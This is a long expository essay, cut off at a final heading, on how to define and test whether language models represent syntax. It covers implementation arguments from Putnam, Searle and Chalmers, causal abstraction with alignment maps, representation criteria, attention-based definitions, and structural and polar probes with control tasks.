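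1. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
2. An object implements an automaton during some period if a mapping from physical states to the automaton's states makes the object's changes match the table.
3. Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, can count as one state in the mapping.
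4. For any automaton, someone can therefore divide the rock's history into intervals and pair each interval with the state that the automaton would be in.

Putnam argues that a rock implements every automaton. His example uses an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's condition is *s*₁ in the first minute, *s*₂ in the second, and so on. If A corresponds to "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B to "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton's table requires.

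The same recipe would give the rock a grammar. A parser that reads "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes nine steps, one for each word, and we can pair each step with a minute of the rock's existence. If such a pairing were enough, "this network has grammar R" would be true of every network and therefore uninformative.

John Searle's argument is less detailed and has a somewhat different target:

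1. Programs operate on symbols, but being a symbol is not a physical property. Something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one.
2. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of WordStar, an early word processor.
3. Under a suitable interpretation, then, the wall is running WordStar.

Searle concludes that whether an object runs a program depends on the observer and is not a fact about the object. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, casts doubt on both cases by pointing out that the same method would make the list of whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on implement any computation, with each number standing for one step. The numbers contribute nothing, because whoever writes the mapping has to work out the steps of the computation first.

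### What a real implementation requires

Chalmers rejects Putnam's second premise as too weak. To implement an automaton, an object must behave correctly in situations that do not arise as well as in those that do. Whenever it is in a state that corresponds to A, however it got there, it must move to a state that corresponds to B, and the same must hold for every line of the table, including lines that are never used. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do between 12:00 and 12:07, and a slight change in its surroundings could have put it in a state with no label. The rock that "parsed" the running example would have done the same thing if the first noun had been "key".

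Chalmers goes on to show, against his own position, that this requirement alone is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. Each dial position can represent a different starting point, and the clock supplies the steps that follow. Such a rock satisfies every counterfactual for every automaton without input. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

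Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because the object has to respond correctly to every possible sequence of inputs, and most objects fail immediately. But Chalmers finds that if an object has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it implements every automaton that has the same outputs. Each input history leaves the object in a different state, so a mapping can pair that history with whatever state the automaton would have reached. For example, a machine that answers "zero" to everything, equipped with a dial and a record, implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then answers "zero" regardless of the result.

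This loophole matters more for syntax than the rock does. A transformer keeps activations for every earlier word, and these can serve as a record of its input. If it also gave the right output for every phrase in the small fragment of English that R and L cover, it would come close to implementing R, L and the device without trees all at once, and having a grammar would be no different from behaving as if one had it.

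Chalmers solves this by describing computations whose states have parts. The state of such a machine is a list of values, and the table specifies how each value depends on the previous ones. An object implements the machine only if each part corresponds to a separate physical region and the object behaves correctly for every combination of values, including combinations that no input would produce. A parser might have one part for the phrase it is building and another for the phrase it still expects. If an object implements this parser, changing only the first part should have exactly the effect that the parser's rules specify.

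An arbitrary mapping can hardly satisfy this requirement. Each part of the object would have to record the previous values of all the parts, so an object with three parts would triple in size at every step. After a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no object we will ever encounter can pass this way.

Chalmers admits that impossibly large objects would still satisfy the account in principle, and he suggests excluding them by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move the contents of memory around. But without this requirement, an arbitrary mapping from the whole system could determine the value of each part, and the division into parts would no longer restrict anything. This makes the account awkward to apply to neural networks, which often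 spread one piece of information over many numbers and use the same numbers for other information.

He answers Searle that observers choose which description of an object interests them, but not whether that description is true. Most objects implement several automata, but only a few implement any given complex one. In *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Shagrir regards multiple implementation as a deeper problem and examines whether other accounts can avoid it. Multiple implementation is a problem for theories on which running the right program is enough for having a mind, because one object might then have several minds. It seems harmless for grammar, because someone who understands both readings of "the keys to the cabinet in the office" needs both groupings anyway.

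Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through when it runs one program on one input. He concludes that no computational account of a system can explain feelings. His argument may have some force for feelings, since it is odd that an experience should depend on what would have happened otherwise. But a grammar has to cover sentences that nobody has yet produced, so an account of having one has to include counterfactuals.

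### Alignment maps and untrained networks

Researchers do test counterfactuals about networks, by intervening on them. One widely used framework, causal abstraction, treats a proposed algorithm as a set of variables and checks whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. In the agreement example, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, the subject's number. The researcher runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", then replaces the activations thought to represent the subject's number in the first run with those from the second. If the network now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", it has behaved as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

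The alignment map, an invertible function φ, determines what gets swapped. It re-expresses the activations from the first run, *h*, and those from the second, *h*′, as new lists of numbers. The researcher copies some entries of φ(*h*′) into φ(*h*), then applies the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations. The simplest φ leaves the activations as they are, so the swap involves individual neurons. A linear φ in effect rotates the activations first, so the swap can involve a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers usually find φ by training it until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

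The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. All finite texts meet this condition.
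2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answers on the task.

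Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, even though it sounds the most demanding. Their proof ignores the rounding of numbers in real computers. They also cite evidence that the third assumption mostly holds in practice, though it can fail in some models.

The proof resembles Chalmers's loophole. Every input produces distinct activations, so φ can in effect identify the input and assign whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. Swaps create new combinations of values, which need activations that lead to the right answer. There are only countably many combinations but uncountably many possible activations, so φ can match each combination with an unused activation that gives the required output. The map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer.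 Chalmers ruled out arbitrary mappings from the whole system by requiring separate regions, but an unrestricted φ allows them again within each layer.

A proof that a map exists does not show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. Their first network was small, with three layers of sixteen neurons. It receives two pairs of items and reports true if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities as a separate step matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the first two, which could suggest that the network keeps the results in those two layers. With a powerful non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, and the apparent location disappeared. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives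 50, on an untrained network with random weights.

The second experiment used Pythia, a set of small language models with published snapshots from different stages of training. The task was to continue texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most powerful map was almost perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

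These results from untrained models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are also stranger, because an untrained Pythia model has no method of doing the task that the algorithm could describe. The map must have learned which activations would push the random layers above it towards one name or the other.

A further test makes the result less alarming. In the main experiment, the map's training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model therefore probably depended on the particular names in the map's training data. The researchers conclude that generalisation to new data should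 be central to such analyses.

In the small network, training also did not always find the maps that the theorem guarantees. One algorithm copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, and even non-linear maps matched it only about half the time. With a thousand training examples, a map could reach over 99 percent on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55 percent, apparently because a map of limited size could memorise a thousand cases but not a million.

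A researcher could try to avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks encode the relevant information linearly, but the evidence for that is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and other work in which non-linear methods recovered syntactic structure better than linear ones. If a model encodes syntax non-linearly, a linear map could miss it. Linear maps also don't fully avoid the problem, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task.

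Alternatively, researchers can report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map and prefer simple maps that do well. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and an earlier dispute about how powerful a probe should be did not produce one. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear encoding in the Pythia experiment but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

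Researchers can adapt the test with new names to agreement by training the map on some nouns and testing it on others, in both the trained model and an untrained copy. If the match held for new nouns only in the trained model, that would be good evidence that it reflects something the model learned in training. It would be weaker evidence about which grammar the model has, because R and L both predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". To tell R and L apart, researchers would have to swap whole phrases such as "the cabinet in the office", which the two grammars disagree about treating as a single unit.

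## What a definition must specify before it can be checked

A researcher could describe success with either kind of swap, of single nouns or of whole phrases, as finding English syntax, although a device with no trees could pass the test with single nouns. To make clear in advance what would count as success, a definition has to settle at least six matters:

1. The structure. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the target could be one fact (the subject is plural), one link (between "keys" and "are") or the whole tree. The fact takes a single yes-or-no value, whereas a dependency tree has to give eight of the nine words a head.
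2. The permitted alignment maps. Since unrestricted maps make the test empty, the definition has to settle whether "plural" may be the value of one neuron, a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated function of the activations. It also has to use the same map for every sentence.
3. The causal role. If a researcher changes "plural" to "singular" in the activations at "cabinet", the model should switch from "are" to "is". It should still expect something like "on the table" afterwards.
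4. The range of new words and constructions. The same state should appear with an invented noun ("the wugs to the cabinet") and perhaps in "Are the keys to the cabinet on the table?" In the question the verb comes first, so a left-to-right model can only use the verb to predict a plural subject. The definition has to settle whether that is still the same structure.
5. The rival rules based on word order. The test needs sentences where "match the first noun", which works for the running example, goes wrong.
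6. The meaning of "located". It could refer to a single neuron, a subspace (a set of directions in the space of activations), a set of weights, or a pattern spread over the whole network.

### Ruling out word order

A common test of agreement, which Kulmizev and Nivre set out in full, has four sentences. Two are grammatical, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinets is on the table", and the other two are the same sentences with the wrong verb. A model has to prefer each grammatical sentence to its ungrammatical version, so it cannot pass by always favouring "are" or by matching the verb to the nearest noun. But the subject is the first noun in all four, so a model that matches the verb to the first noun gets a perfect score.

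Other constructions have their own shortcuts. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of turning a statement into a question. A word-order rule moves the first "is", while a structural rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" For "The man who is tall is happy", the structural rule gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" and the word-order rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?"

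Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". This is good evidence against a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, but this sentence pair does not exclude a rule that it agrees with the first noun.

### What "located" could mean

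Futrell and Mahowald imagine a researcher who finds a single neuron that tracks c-command, a relation linguists use in many rules. Roughly, a word c-commands everything else inside the smallest branching constituent that contains it, so "are" c-commands "table" but not "cabinet". The researcher represents every pair of words in a sentence, and the neuron is positive exactly when the first word c-commands the second.

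They stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result. Even if one did, the neuron's behaviour would show only a correlation until an intervention showed that later layers depend on it. The neuron would also hold the structure of the current sentence, while the rule that computes c-command would be in the weights that feed the neuron.

A definition must limit how large a location can be, because otherwise "in the whole network" would always be a correct but useless answer. If a researcher claims, for example, that the rule for agreement is in the weights of three attention heads, removing those heads should damage agreement much more than removing three others does, and should leave most other abilities intact.

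Perhaps no small part of the model will pass such a test. Futrell and Mahowald think syntax would still be real, because they treat it as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern, an abstraction that allows simple predictions even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. Dennett points out that people believe the moon is not made of cheese without ever having had the thought, so probably nothing in their heads is specifically that belief. If the concept of a grammatical subject is like this, a model could have syntax that nobody can locate, even with a precise definition.

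### Information, use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) explains the causal role in more detail. Her example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, but this requires an account of what it means for a model to take a word for anything. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

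Information has a standard measure. If *Z* is the subject's number and *h* the activations, the information that one carries about the other is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the number before anyone looks at the activations and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits. This criterion is easy to meet. The word vectors at the bottom of the network already carry the information, since "keys" is among them, even though the network has not yet done anything with it.

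Harding's test of whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention that makes the activations less informative about that property and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Suppose a probe at "cabinet" gives "plural" a probability of 95 percent before the intervention and 50 percent after it, so the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the model then chooses verb forms less accurately, it was using the information.

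Testing an intervention with one probe is not enough, because later layers may use the information differently from the probe. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every successful and plausible probe less certain. She leaves open which probes are plausible, but suggests that they should be as simple as their success allows and should suit the part of the network they stand in for. It is also hard to remove the information without changing anything else in the activations. If the same activation values encode both "plural" and the identity of the noun, erasing them could make the model choose the wrong verb because it lost the noun's identity rather than its plurality.

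The third criterion concerns mistakes. In a later version of the paper, Harding explains that activations misrepresent an input when they lead the rest of the model to treat it as having a property it lacks. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If the activations mark the subject as singular, and correcting them restores "are", the model represents the subject's number but got it wrong in this case. If they already mark the subject as plural, the fault is in a later step.

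*Representation in large language models* (2025) has an almost identical information condition but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. The criterion seems worth keeping for syntax, because people also make agreement errors after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", and a definition should not treat every error as evidence that a grammar is absent.

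The paper also objects that Harding's account depends on the choice of task. It accepts this for her practical purposes but not in a general theory. The limitation is more serious for grammar, because a state that the model uses only to choose between "is" and "are" would meet all three criteria for that task. Linguists use the notion of a subject because it explains many things, including verb forms, word order and which noun "themselves" refers to. A definition of "subject" should therefore require the same state to play a role in several of these.

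### Whether a model learns syntax, can learn it or needs it

Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish three questions that studies often conflate: whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax from its training, whether it can, and whether it needs to. A single success shows that a model can learn something, but no number of failures shows that it can't. In 2016, for example, Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on plain text and got largely negative results on subject-verb agreement. The same type of network succeeded when they trained it directly on choosing verb forms. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got positive results from plain text as well.

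Whether a model needs syntax is harder to establish. Glavaš and Vulić trained BERT and a related model to produce dependency trees, then trained them further on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. The syntax training brought negligible improvement on these tasks. The tasks may not require syntax, or the models may already have had as much as they could use. Only the first explanation would mean that syntax is unnecessary, and neither would show where it is in the weights.

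A claim about where syntax is located concerns what one particular trained model does, so it needs evidence from that model. The choice of syntactic tree also matters. Kulmizev and Nivre report a 2020 study that used probes to recover Universal Dependencies trees and surface-syntactic trees from the same models. The probes recovered both kinds about equally well in some collections of sentences, but recovered one kind much better in others. The researchers attributed these differences partly to factors such as average tree height and probe type, so a better score doesn't necessarily show which tree the model uses.

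### A definition in terms of attention

The criterion of attention-detectability, which Marcolli presents from joint work with Berwick and Chomsky, is more specific about mechanism. Let *T* be the tree of a sentence, *h*(*T*) its head, and *s*(*ℓ*) the vector for a word *ℓ*. A relation such as "subject of" is a function *ρ* that is 1 for a pair of words that stand in the relation and 0 for any other pair. The attention from the head to each word is

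A(*h*(*T*), *ℓ*) = softmax(Q*s*(*h*(*T*)) · K*s*(*ℓ*))

and *ℓ*ₘₐₓ is the word that receives the most. The relation is exactly attention-detectable if there exist linear maps Q and K, and a way of choosing heads, such that

*ρ*(*h*(*T*), *ℓ*ₘₐₓ) = 1

for every tree to which that choice of heads applies. It is approximately detectable if the average of *ρ*(*h*(*T*), *ℓ*ₘₐₓ) is close to 1 over a large enough set of trees.

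A small invented example shows how little this can require. Give each word three numbers, which record whether it is a verb, whether it is a noun and whether it is a plural noun. Let Q keep the first number and K add the other two. With "are" as the head of the running example, the results are:

| Word | Vector | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 39% |
| cabinet, table | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 14% each |
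| are | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 5% |
| the (three times), to, on | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5% each |

These maps satisfy the definition for this sentence because "keys" is the subject and receives the most attention. But they only detect plural nouns, so in "The key to the cabinets is on the table" they would give the most attention to "cabinets" instead of the subject, "key".

More detailed vectors would let K rank individual nouns, with "keys" above "cabinets". That gives the right answer for "The keys to the cabinets are old" and the wrong one for "The cabinets for the keys are old". No choice of Q and K can handle both sentences if each word has the same vector wherever it occurs, because "keys" and "cabinets" then get the same scores in both. Q and K can therefore fail to meet the definition, but they could meet it without any syntax if "keys" rather than "cabinets" were the subject of every sentence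 tested. Vectors from a deeper layer of a transformer also reflect the surrounding words. With these, Q and K could succeed because earlier layers, not Q and K, had identified the subject.

The existence of suitable maps does not show that a trained model contains them, and nobody trained the maps in the example. To make a claim about a trained model, a researcher would have to take Q and K from the weights of one of its attention heads and test them on new sentences, including ones where the first or nearest noun is not the subject. Marcolli gives a diagnostic for this that compares the highest attention on any word with the highest attention on a word in the right relation. A gap between the two shows in which part of a tree the highest attention falls on a word in the wrong relation.

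Marcolli also describes syntax trees as imperfectly encoded in the "weights" of attention modules. The term needs care because the attention shares in the table are activations, and only Q and K are weights.

The definition has a further problem with models that read from left to right. Such a model predicts "are" at the position of "cabinet". Attention from "are" back to "keys" comes too late to influence that prediction, so a model could satisfy the definition through a link that doesn't affect which verb it predicts.

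### Linguistic theory first, or the network first

All these proposals start with a category from linguistics and look for it in the network. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend this order in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to commentaries on their earlier article. They argue that anyone who wants to explain how language works in a brain or a model has to use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them".

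The alternative is to decompose the network into parts without reference to grammar and name the parts afterwards. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, re-describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned inventory. The idea has a precedent in linguistics. In the mid-twentieth century, Zellig Harris developed discovery procedures to extract linguistic units from text, including one that used the probability of each next element to find boundaries inside words. Marcolli compares efforts to reverse-engineer transformers with Harris's programme as a criticism, because she believes his statistical picture of syntax has been known to be inaccurate since 1955.

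Starting from the network has the advantage that it can reveal categories missing from the theory. A search for noun phrases and verb phrases would miss a component that responds to sequences like "are on the". Kulmizev and Nivre likewise prefer, other things being equal, methods that presuppose no particular kind of tree, because results from other methods hold only if the chosen tree is right. But they add that avoiding such presuppositions altogether would rule out some useful methods.

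The difficulty is in naming the components. A component active at "keys" in the running example might stand for a plural noun, a subject, the first noun, or an object that opens locks. "The guard lost the keys" helps separate these possibilities because "keys" is neither its subject nor its first noun. But only someone who already has the concept of a subject would think to use that sentence.

A study of BERT by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), which Futrell and Mahowald cite, lends some support to both sides. It found that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree. The subjects of passive verbs and of verbs without an object were less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object. A definition with a sharp boundary would have hidden this, yet the researchers discovered it by looking for subjects. In practice the order probably matters less than whether the test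 is independent, so a researcher who names a component after seeing what it responds to needs new sentences to check the name.

Some people doubt that either approach will work. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. The argument is weaker for agreement, because linguists have a simple rule that works for most sentences. Futrell and Mahowald expect approximate answers, and warn that no one will find a circuit in a large network or a brain that implements a rule exactly. A definition should therefore also state how close a match has to be.

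### Networks that can approximate anything

Some critics think we can't learn anything about grammar from language models, however good the definition. They argue that neural networks can learn to approximate any pattern, so their success with English is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald explain the objection by comparing neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' motions. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so their success with the planets revealed nothing about how planets really move.

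Futrell and Mahowald reply to the objection by distinguishing what a network could represent from what it tends to learn. A network able to represent both "match the subject" and "match the nearest noun" may still tend to learn one of them when both fit the training data. A learner can avoid bad rules even if it can represent them, contrary to what researchers used to assume. Networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their training data often generalise better than smaller ones, apparently because training favours simple solutions.

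Their main evidence about language is a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, which trained the GPT-2 architecture on English and on altered versions meant to be impossible as human languages. One version shuffled the words by a fixed but extremely complicated rule. Another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) from the verb. The models learned English faster than the altered versions. The commentators Bowers and Mitchell claim that only two of the altered languages were harder than English, but Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the study, say all of them were.

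This is good evidence against the claim that the architecture would learn any language equally well, but much weaker evidence that the model contains a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald identify, among other biases, information locality, a preference for languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together. That bias could make English easier to learn than a shuffled version even if the model represents no syntactic trees.

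The objection is about what the architecture could do with suitable weights, but a search inside a trained model examines one particular set of weights. Engineers can likewise find out which program a general-purpose computer is running, even though it could run any program. The comparison with epicycles applies better to unrestricted alignment maps.

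## Reading sentence trees out of a model's activations

The best-known method for finding whole syntax trees in a model's activations is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from a network's activations. The structural probe avoids unrestricted alignment maps by allowing only a linear one. On this approach, a model has syntax if one fixed linear probe can recover the correct tree of any sentence from its activations.

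### From distances to a tree

The structural probe relies on representing a dependency tree as a table of distances between words. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the Universal Dependencies (UD) tree of "Keys to cabinets rust", "keys" attaches to "rust", "cabinets" to "keys", and "to" to "cabinets". So "rust" is one link away from "keys", two from "cabinets" and three from "to". Joining every pair of words at distance 1 redraws the tree.

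Hewitt and Manning proposed that language models store these distances geometrically. Let *h*ᵢ be the activations at word *i* in one layer. They reflect much besides syntax, so the probe multiplies them by a matrix B, which can keep some directions and discard others. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is

d̂(*i*, *j*) = ‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Squaring helps because the links on a path can point in perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances then add up along the path, as the number of links does.

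Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word has four activations and the last one records its position in the sentence:

- keys: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- to: (1, 1, 1, 2)
- cabinets: (1, 1, 0, 3)
- rust: (0, 0, 0, 4)

Let B keep the first three numbers and drop the fourth. The squared distances before and after B are:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Before B | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 2 | 3 | 2 |
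| keys, cabinets | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| keys, rust | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| to, rust | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| cabinets, rust | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The last step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A standard algorithm joins the closest pair first, then the next closest, and skips any pair that already has a path between its words. Before B is applied, the algorithm joins each word to its neighbour in the sentence, which gives the wrong tree. After B is applied, it joins the three pairs at distance 1, which gives the correct tree.

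This B works because it was made for the example. A real one starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it on sentences that linguists have already annotated with trees. The aim is to minimise

Σₛ (1/*n*ₛ²) Σᵢⱼ |d(*i*, *j*) − d̂(*i*, *j*)|

where *n*ₛ is the number of words in sentence *s* and d is the true distance in its tree. In the example, this error is 2.5 before B and 0 after it. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the same B has to serve every sentence. Researchers then test it on new sentences and usually report the proportion of correct links it recovers.

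Distances do not identify which word in a link is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth, its distance from the top of the tree. In the example, the squared lengths after applying B are 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys", 2 for "cabinets" and 3 for "to". The head of each link is the word with the shorter vector.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

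The recovered tree still has no labels, so it does not distinguish a subject from an object. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) suggested that models encode this distinction in the direction from one word's vector to the other's. In the example, the step from "rust" to its subject "keys" is (1, 0, 0), and the step from "keys" to "cabinets" is (0, 1, 0). If subject links pointed in the direction (1, 0, 0) in every sentence, a researcher could recognise them by it. The opposite direction, (-1, 0, 0), would show that the head and the dependent had changed places.

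Their "polar probe" is a single matrix B with two training objectives. One is the structural probe's. The other compares pairs of links, *s* and *s*′, by the cosine of the angle between B*s* and B*s*′, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The penalty for each pair is

(cos(B*s*, B*s*′) − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. After training, the researchers average the vectors of each type. They assign a new link to the type whose average is closest to parallel with it, in either direction, and the sign of the cosine then identifies the head.

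They trained the probe on annotated English web text, then measured how well the angle between two links distinguished pairs of the same type from pairs of different types. Guessing would score 50 percent. The polar probe scored 95 percent and the structural probe 74. The untransformed activations scored 80, probably because words with the same part of speech lie close together. On a model with random weights, the polar probe scored only 50. Non-linear alignment maps have succeeded even on untrained networks, but this score suggests that the linear probe could not produce the result by itself.

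A stricter score counts a link as correct only if the probe identifies the right two words, type and direction. On this score, the probe reached 70.2 percent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. The claim by Diego-Simón and colleagues that the trees are "fully represented" is therefore too strong. The probe worked best on Llama-2 with 128 dimensions, an order of magnitude fewer than the layer has, so the information it uses takes up a fairly small part of the activations.

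### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe trained on annotated trees may succeed because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model's activations encode syntax. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with control tasks that have nothing to do with language. For parts of speech, the control task randomly gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "keys" might always count as an adverb. For dependency links, it randomly assigns every word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can succeed at these tasks only by memorising the assignment for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

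They tested several probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Task and type of probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(A bilinear probe compares two words through a single matrix, much as an attention head does. A hidden layer makes a probe non-linear.)

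For parts of speech, the linear probe was nearly as accurate as the more powerful one and much worse at memorising, so its accuracy is better evidence about what ELMo encodes. The results for links between words are weaker evidence, because even the simple probe learned arbitrary attachments almost as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe in these experiments.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same tag wherever it occurs, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity is choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since people who learn a language memorise a lot too. Voita and Titov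 (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure, roughly, how compactly someone could write down the correct labels with the probe's help. This penalises both the probe's errors and its complexity.

A probe for sentence trees could do rather well just by linking words that stand close together. This is probably a greater danger than memorising words, because a probe that knows only the words cannot tell that "keys" is the subject in one sentence and the object in another. The control task can be adapted to this shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which is about reasoning, assigns random labels by position in a chain of steps instead of by word. A syntactic version could assign random links by the distance between two words.

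### Whether activations can add anything to the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection. Let T be a grammatical property, S a sentence and R the activations that a model computes from it:

1. Processing can lose information but never add any, so the activations carry at most as much information about the property as the sentence does: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so someone could in principle work backwards from R to S.
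3. Working backwards is processing too, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
4. The two amounts are therefore equal.

If probing measures how much information about syntax the activations contain, we already know the result, because they contain exactly as much as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a property of English rather than of the model. On this view, extracting the syntax is the same as learning the task, and researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

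Defenders of probing usually reply that it measures how easily information can be extracted. Extracting a tree from a string of words takes a parser, but a single matrix may be enough to extract it from a middle layer's activations. If so, the earlier layers must have done most of the parsing. Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a reasonable goal, but point out that nobody had defined it rigorously. Counting a probe's layers doesn't adequately measure its complexity, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if that layer is large enough. Restricting probes to linear maps is at least not arbitrary, since attention heads also begin by multiplying activations by matrices. Information that a linear probe can read is therefore in a form that later layers could use.

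They also compared how much multilingual BERT and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, help a powerful probe in eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about the type of a dependency link was 4.48 bits. FastText vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.45. BERT's gain over fastText, 0.55 bits, is 12 percent of the initial uncertainty and was the largest in any of the languages.

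Pimentel and colleagues regard this gain as small, but it is more than half of what fastText had left unresolved. The experiment is a weak test of whether a probe can recover trees, because it gave the probe each word with its head and asked it to predict only the type of link between them. For parts of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five languages. In several others it did worse, which the theory rules out for perfect probes. The researchers attribute this to limited training data, and the result shows that real probes can be far from the ideal ones in the proof.

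### Two trees from the same activations

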